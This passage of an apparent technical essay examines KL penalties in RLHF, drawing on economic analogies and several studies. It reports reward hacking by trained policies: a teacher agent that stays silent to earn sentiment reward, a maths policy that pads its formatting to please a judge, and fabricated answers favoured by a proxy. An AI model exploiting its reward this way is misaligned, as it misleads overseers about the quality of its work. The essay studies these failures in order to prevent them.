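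A more capable imitator doesn't necessarily solve this. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the imitator must keep giving the second some weight. If the second hypothesis has a program 20 bits longer, its weight is at least about a millionth of the first's. A policy can then switch to reward-maximizing behaviour after the event with a KL from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long that behaviour continues.

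More training data helps very little, because as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The ideal imitator can't be built, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, so they tested whether simple but unhuman behaviour incurs only a small KL penalty under a real model.

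Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the reference for the KL limit. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. With a constant KL penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy or never started to learn, so they built the agent's network so that its total KL for a conversation couldn't exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

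With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing in return, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the reference model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added little KL. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, its behavior shifted the same way, but it did not always keep both sides silent.

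Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared transcripts in pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it judged each teacher better.

| Comparison | Policy with the smaller KL | Policy with the larger KL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Reference model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 17.7% |

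Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Since log 22,000 is about 10, the agent's KL from real human conversation was probably above 10 nats even when its KL from the reference model was below 10. The experiment used one artificial task and a crude reward, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. It does show that a simple exploit can have a much smaller KL from a real model than its rarity among people would suggest.

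Longer conversations didn't dilute the effect. With a total KL budget of 10 nats, the share of empty replies was about the same as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats it was higher. Switching to empty replies adds KL only once but increases reward at every exchange. If the switch took 10 nats and added 0.1 reward per exchange, the penalty at λ = 0.05 would be 0.5, and the extra reward would match it after five exchanges. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total KL instead of KL per token.

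They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, which adds up the changes in probability regardless of how rare each response was. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

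The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of those people is among the plausible hypotheses, the reference never overestimates how likely they are to take an action, so a KL budget measured from it is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people themselves.

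Nobody has found a practical way to compute such a reference, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also point out that any KL limit that prevents radically unhuman behaviour may hold back superhuman performance, because the penalty is large for a response no person would give, even when it is better than anything a person would write.

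## Who sets the cost, and what happens when it is changed or removed?

A trainer who decides that a KL limit holds back useful behaviour can loosen or drop it. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the cost of gaming is a fact about the applicants, so Jury can't change it and can only take it into account when she sets the pass mark.

### A cost that the designer chooses

Suppose Jury could also choose the cost of coaching. When coaching costs 0.2 per point, she has to publish a mark of 80 to admit the applicants whose honest score is above 70, and those who would honestly score below 80 have to buy coaching even though they already qualify. If she could raise the price until nobody bought coaching, a mark of 70 would admit the right applicants without that waste. A prohibitive price suits her because every change in an applicant's score is gaming.

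A trainer can choose a λ so large that the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference policy. This prevents gaming but also prevents improvement, so any useful λ is a compromise between limiting gaming and letting the policy improve.

The trainer also supplies the reward model and the reference policy. Subtracting λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each response's proxy reward is the same as announcing a different reward, so the penalty is as much part of the rule as it is a cost of responding to the rule.

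In this respect the KL penalty resembles a tax. A government sets a tax's rate and can change or abolish it, and paying the tax uses nothing up, whereas coaching uses up the applicant's time. Economists recommend taxing a harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm it does. The coefficient worked out earlier from the fitted best-of-n curves, λ = β·a/α, is such a rate.

After training, the trainer doesn't count the KL penalty as a loss. If two policies earn the same gold reward at divergences of 5 and 30 nats, the difference in divergence gives the trainer no reason to prefer one. But if two applicants buy 5 and 30 hours of coaching to reach the same score, the second has actually given up 25 more hours.

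### Training and use

Manipulation costs usually recur. A spammer loses revenue on every message from which they remove a malware link. The KL penalty applies only while the trainer is adjusting the policy. Once the model is in use, it draws responses from the trained distribution, and if it has learned to pad its answers, it can keep padding them with no further λ·KL penalty.

The penalty is also averaged over only the training prompts, so a policy can diverge a long way on other kinds of prompt without affecting the objective.

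Best-of-n sampling does have a recurring cost, as spamming does, but it falls on the developer. To reach a divergence of 5.91 nats, the developer has to draw 1,000 responses for every answer and pay for the computing, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same divergence draws only one.

### KL as an agent's own cost of effort

In some economic models, the agent does bear a KL cost. They concern moral hazard, the problem that arises when one person's hidden actions affect another person's money. Krähmer (2026), in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, describes an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money for a project. The entrepreneur issues a security that pays the investor S(x) if the project returns x, and then secretly chooses a probability distribution F over returns, at a cost C(F). The entrepreneur's payoff is

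E[x − S(x)] − C(F).

If C(F) is λ times the KL divergence from the distribution that would arise without effort, the entrepreneur's objective is the RLHF objective with the entrepreneur's share of the return as the reward. The best response is again exponential tilting. According to Krähmer, *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) uses costs from the wider class of divergences, which includes KL.

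The parties to the contract can't change C, so they look for the security that causes the smallest loss from lax effort and excessive risk-taking. Hebert shows that the variance of the security's payoff summarizes this loss. Debt has the lowest variance among securities with the same expected value that respect limited liability, which means that the investor never has to pay in and never receives more than the project returns.

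The KL case shows where the variance comes from. An entrepreneur who kept the whole return would choose the distribution F* that maximizes E[x] − λ·KL. By the identity derived earlier for the penalized objective, any other choice falls short of that maximum by λ times its KL divergence from F*. Issuing the security tilts F* by a factor of exp(−S/λ). For a small tilt, the divergence is about Var(S)/(2λ²), so the loss is about

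Var(S)/(2λ).

Suppose returns of 0, 2 and 4 are equally likely under F*. A debt that pays the investor 1.5 whenever the project can afford it is worth 1 on average, and so is a half share of the returns. The variance is 0.50 for the debt and 0.67 for the share, and the exact losses at λ = 4 are 0.067 and 0.082. A constant payment of 1 would cause no loss, but the project can't pay it when the return is 0.

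The loss includes the entrepreneur's effort because a person actually exerts it. Here, KL is a cost the agent already has when entering the contract, and the designer adjusts the rule to it, as Jury does. The agent's choice has the same mathematics as in RLHF, but the two cases differ in who bears the cost and who can change it.

KL is an odd measure of effort, though, because the entrepreneur incurs a cost for making the project worse as well as for making it better. Krähmer assumes that better distributions of returns always cost more, and he excludes divergences because they violate this assumption.

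### Limits that remain without a penalty

At λ = 0 the objective contains no cost, but a training run still can't reach every policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared nine training methods without an explicit KL penalty. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model and measured gold reward with a larger one. Gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats with PPO and 39 nats with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt.

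In each round of both algorithms, the trainer samples responses from a frozen copy of the current policy and then trains the policy on them. A clipped objective stops rewarding further increases in a response's probability once the response is, say, 1.2 times as likely as in the frozen copy. If the clip were a hard limit, a response that starts at 0.1 per cent would need at least 38 rounds to reach 90 per cent. But the clip only removes the incentive to go further, so an update aimed at other responses can still raise that response's probability past the threshold. The clip slows the policy's change but does not limit how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

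Sampling is a stricter limit than the penalty, because the trainer can only reinforce responses that are sampled. Suppose a run draws 256,000 responses and the reference policy produces some exploit once in a million draws. The chance that the exploit appears at all is about 23 per cent. If its proxy reward is one point above everything else, the optimal policy at λ = 0.05 would produce it 99.8 per cent of the time, but the run will probably never sample it.

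An exploit's rarity stops protecting against it once the policy has sampled it. Training then reinforces the exploit, so the policy produces it more often and training reinforces it again. The KL penalty on a response, by contrast, grows as the policy produces it more often. A network can also reach a rare response through milder versions that are easier to find.

The trainer chooses the number of rounds, the clip and the number of samples. The rarity of a response under the reference policy is closer to a fact that the trainer has to work around, as Jury works around the price of coaching. But rarity makes a response hard to find, whatever its value, and adds no penalty for giving it once it is found.

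### Adjusting λ to hit a target

Developers have adjusted the penalty during training since the early work on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues describe a rule that changes λ after each update to keep the divergence near a target:

new λ = λ·(1 + 0.1·e),

where e is the relative difference between the measured KL and the target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the KL is 30 per cent above the target, e is 0.2 and λ rises by 2 per cent. At that rate λ doubles in 35 updates.

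This rule turns the penalty into a KL budget, so doubling the reward model's scores would move the policy only until λ rose to compensate. A regulator does much the same by adjusting a pollution tax until emissions meet a quota. The final tax rate then reflects how much firms want to pollute, not how much harm the pollution does. No manipulation cost in Jury's game adjusts to the stakes in this way.

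### Moving the reference policy

A trainer can also change the reference policy from which the penalty measures divergence. Ackermann and colleagues replace it with the current policy every 200 training steps, a method called Reference Resets. They took the method from earlier work on reasoning models, which used it to keep the KL term from outweighing the reward.

The tilting formula predicts that resets only weaken the penalty. Each stage multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/λ), so after k stages the optimal policy is proportional to

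π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/λ).

Resetting the reference to the current policy after each of k stages leads to the same optimum as a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of λ/k. In the earlier example with a plain, a padded and a fabricated answer, four stages at λ = 1 give the same result as one stage at λ = 0.25, where the policy fabricates 99.6 per cent of the time. Splitting a shift into short moves reduces the total penalty because KL grows with the square of a small shift. Moving a normal distribution by four standard deviations gives a divergence of 8 nats, but four moves of one standard deviation, each measured from a fresh reference, add up to 2 nats. With enough resets, a policy could move far from the original reference while incurring little total penalty.

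The experiments didn't support this. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8B reward model as the gold standard. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored higher than a reference summary.

| Policy | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
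| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the fourth. They had little effect on DPO, which has no separate reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets were just a weaker penalty by comparing a run at λ = 0.3 with resets to a run at λ = 0.06 without them. By step 1,200 the two had reached similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. They also tried keeping the original reference and dividing λ by the current stage number, which should give the same optimal policy as the resets at every stage. This decaying λ beat a constant one but did not match the resets.

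They attribute the difference to how accurate the proxy is on the policy's own responses. After each reset, the reward rises quickly, and so does the size of the policy gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters. Once the reward levels off, the gradient and the proxy's errors on the policy's responses shrink together, so the next stage starts from a reference around which the proxy is more reliable. A decaying λ weakens the penalty for moving away from the old reference but doesn't keep the policy near the better region. But at the same measured proxy error, runs with resets still had higher gold rewards, so accuracy may not fully explain the difference.

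Longer stages worked better, but 400 steps per stage required too much compute. Resets help only if each stage runs well past the point where the proxy reward stops rising.

### Penalizing the gradient instead

If the proxy tends to be accurate where gradients are small, a trainer could drop the KL term and penalize the gradient directly. Ackermann and colleagues call this gradient regularization. The new objective is the average proxy reward minus γ times the squared length of the policy gradient, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

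Each update computes the gradient, shifts the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction makes the gradient smaller. In one set of runs, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

The argument for gradient regularization starts from pairs of similar responses. Suppose two responses are so alike that their gold rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by at least 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators should prefer one of them at most 62 per cent of the time, but the proxy predicts at least 88 per cent, so it must be wrong about this pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's excess prediction loss on the policy's responses is at least 2·(0.88 − 0.62)²,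 or about 0.13, times the share of such pairs. They also prove that such pairs are rare when the policy is at a flat maximum of the reward, where small changes in the parameters barely change the score. Gradient regularization steers training towards these flat maxima.

The second proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a normal distribution over them, and neither is true of text. The argument also needs a distance between responses, which Na and colleagues had to approximate for their transport penalty. It doesn't cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region, as a reward model that gives every long answer a high score might be.

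On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, gradient regularization won 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 per cent of comparisons for the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B policies, about two to six points more than the best KL penalty. Reference Resets won 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5B policy. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by about two to three points, but Reference Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

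Gradient regularization is less like a manipulation cost than the KL penalty is. It lets a policy move any distance from its starting point without penalty, as long as the reward is flat where the policy ends up.

### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers now drop the penalty without replacing it, mostly when a program can check the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the open project Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) showed that plain PPO with rule-based rewards can improve reasoning at scale without a KL term. DAPO, another open training system from 2025, removed the term from GRPO when training models to write long chains of reasoning. Its developers argue that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

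Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of two open model families, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, also removed the penalty, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it to make training more stable. Ackermann and colleagues describe removing the penalty as the general practice in recent work with checkable rewards.

Their own experiments show how much the type of reward matters. They trained Qwen models on school-level maths problems from GSM8K with two types of reward. One came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other came from a small language model that scored the response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. Both also included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

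| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by eight points for the smaller policy and made no real difference for the larger one. With the judge, the 1.5B policy ended up far worse than before training when the penalty was dropped. Policies trained this way learned to add extra brackets and new formatting tags, which the judge rewarded. The comparison is a little unfair to the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues carried over λ = 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it, but tried two learning rates for the other methods.

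Checkable rewards can also be gamed. On GSM8K, formatting was worth a total of 3 points and a correct answer 2, and the policy trained without a KL penalty concentrated on formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy without the penalty kept rising slightly on the easiest categories after step 250 but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest.

Improving the judge is another remedy. A 0.5B policy trained without a penalty against a 4B judge did about as well as one trained with gradient regularization against a 1.5B judge, and the runs took 88 and 84 minutes, respectively. So a trainer can often choose between a better judge and a stronger penalty.

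### Changing the reward instead of the cost

Wang and colleagues think trainers should work on the reward. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a flawed proxy can do by limiting how far the policy can move, but leaves the policy maximizing the same flawed proxy within that limit.

Their alternative is to assume that the proxy may be wrong by a total of δ across all responses to a prompt, and to choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Robust methods usually maximize the worst-case reward, but Wang and colleagues minimize the worst-case regret, which is how much more reward the best policy would have earned if the trainer had known the true scores. The method is named after the Wasserstein distance, which it measures between reward functions, whereas Na and colleagues measured it between policies.

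For rewards r and a policy π, the worst-case regret is

δ + max over y of (r(y) − δ·π(y)) − E[r].

The maximum is reached at a response that scores highly but that the policy rarely gives, because underrating such a response would be the worst mistake. The optimal policy therefore gives the top-scoring response the most probability and spreads the rest over responses that score nearly as high. As δ grows, the policy approaches an even spread over all responses.

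During training, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of sampled responses like these. It also raises δ as the policy moves away from the reference because, under the entropy inequality used earlier, the proxy's average error can grow with KL. KL still serves here as a measure of how far to distrust the proxy.

The table gives each method's gain over the starting policy at the point where its gold reward peaked, averaged over five runs.

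| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The full version had the highest gold reward of the nine methods, and the four not in the table peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. But none of the nine used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that a better reward works better than KL control. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to make a first estimate of δ and to tune the other settings. In practice, a trainer would need human labels to do this.

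### The case for keeping the penalty

The optimal policy under worst-case regret depends on the proxy's scores and δ, not on the reference policy. An earlier example had an ordinary, a careful and a fabricated answer, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 79.9, 20 and 0.1 per cent. The optimal policies give these average gold rewards when the proxy is right and the rare answer is excellent, and when the rare answer is a fabrication with a gold reward of −2.

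| Policy | Share of the rare answer | Gold reward if the proxy is right | Gold reward if the rare answer is a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Worst-case reward, δ = 3 | 50% | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Worst-case regret, δ = 3 | 83% | 2.67 | −1.50 |

Wang and colleagues prove that worst-case regret does at least as well as worst-case reward when the proxy ranks the responses correctly, as it does in the third column. When the proxy scores a fabrication highest, the fabrication gets at least a third of the probability at every value of δ. These policies are fully optimized, whereas a real run starts from the reference and stops early. But of the three methods, only the KL penalty has an optimum that depends on how rare the answer was to begin with.

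That makes the penalty most useful when a trainer suspects that the proxy has serious errors but doesn't know where they are. If the errors are light-tailed, the entropy inequality limits the gap for every policy within a KL budget, even if no one knows which responses the proxy overrates. This fits the judge experiment, where the KL penalty kept a 1.5B policy at 55.5 per cent while the unpenalized one fell to 1.9 per cent. With a reliable checker, there is less to protect against, and the penalty mostly slows learning.

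The limit is loose at the divergences that unpenalized runs reach. If the errors have a scale of 1, a KL of 32 nats allows a gap of up to 8 points, several times the gains in the benchmark above. The penalty also protects only if λ is suitable. In the example, the policy's average gold reward at λ = 0.25 is −1.80, lower than under either robust method.
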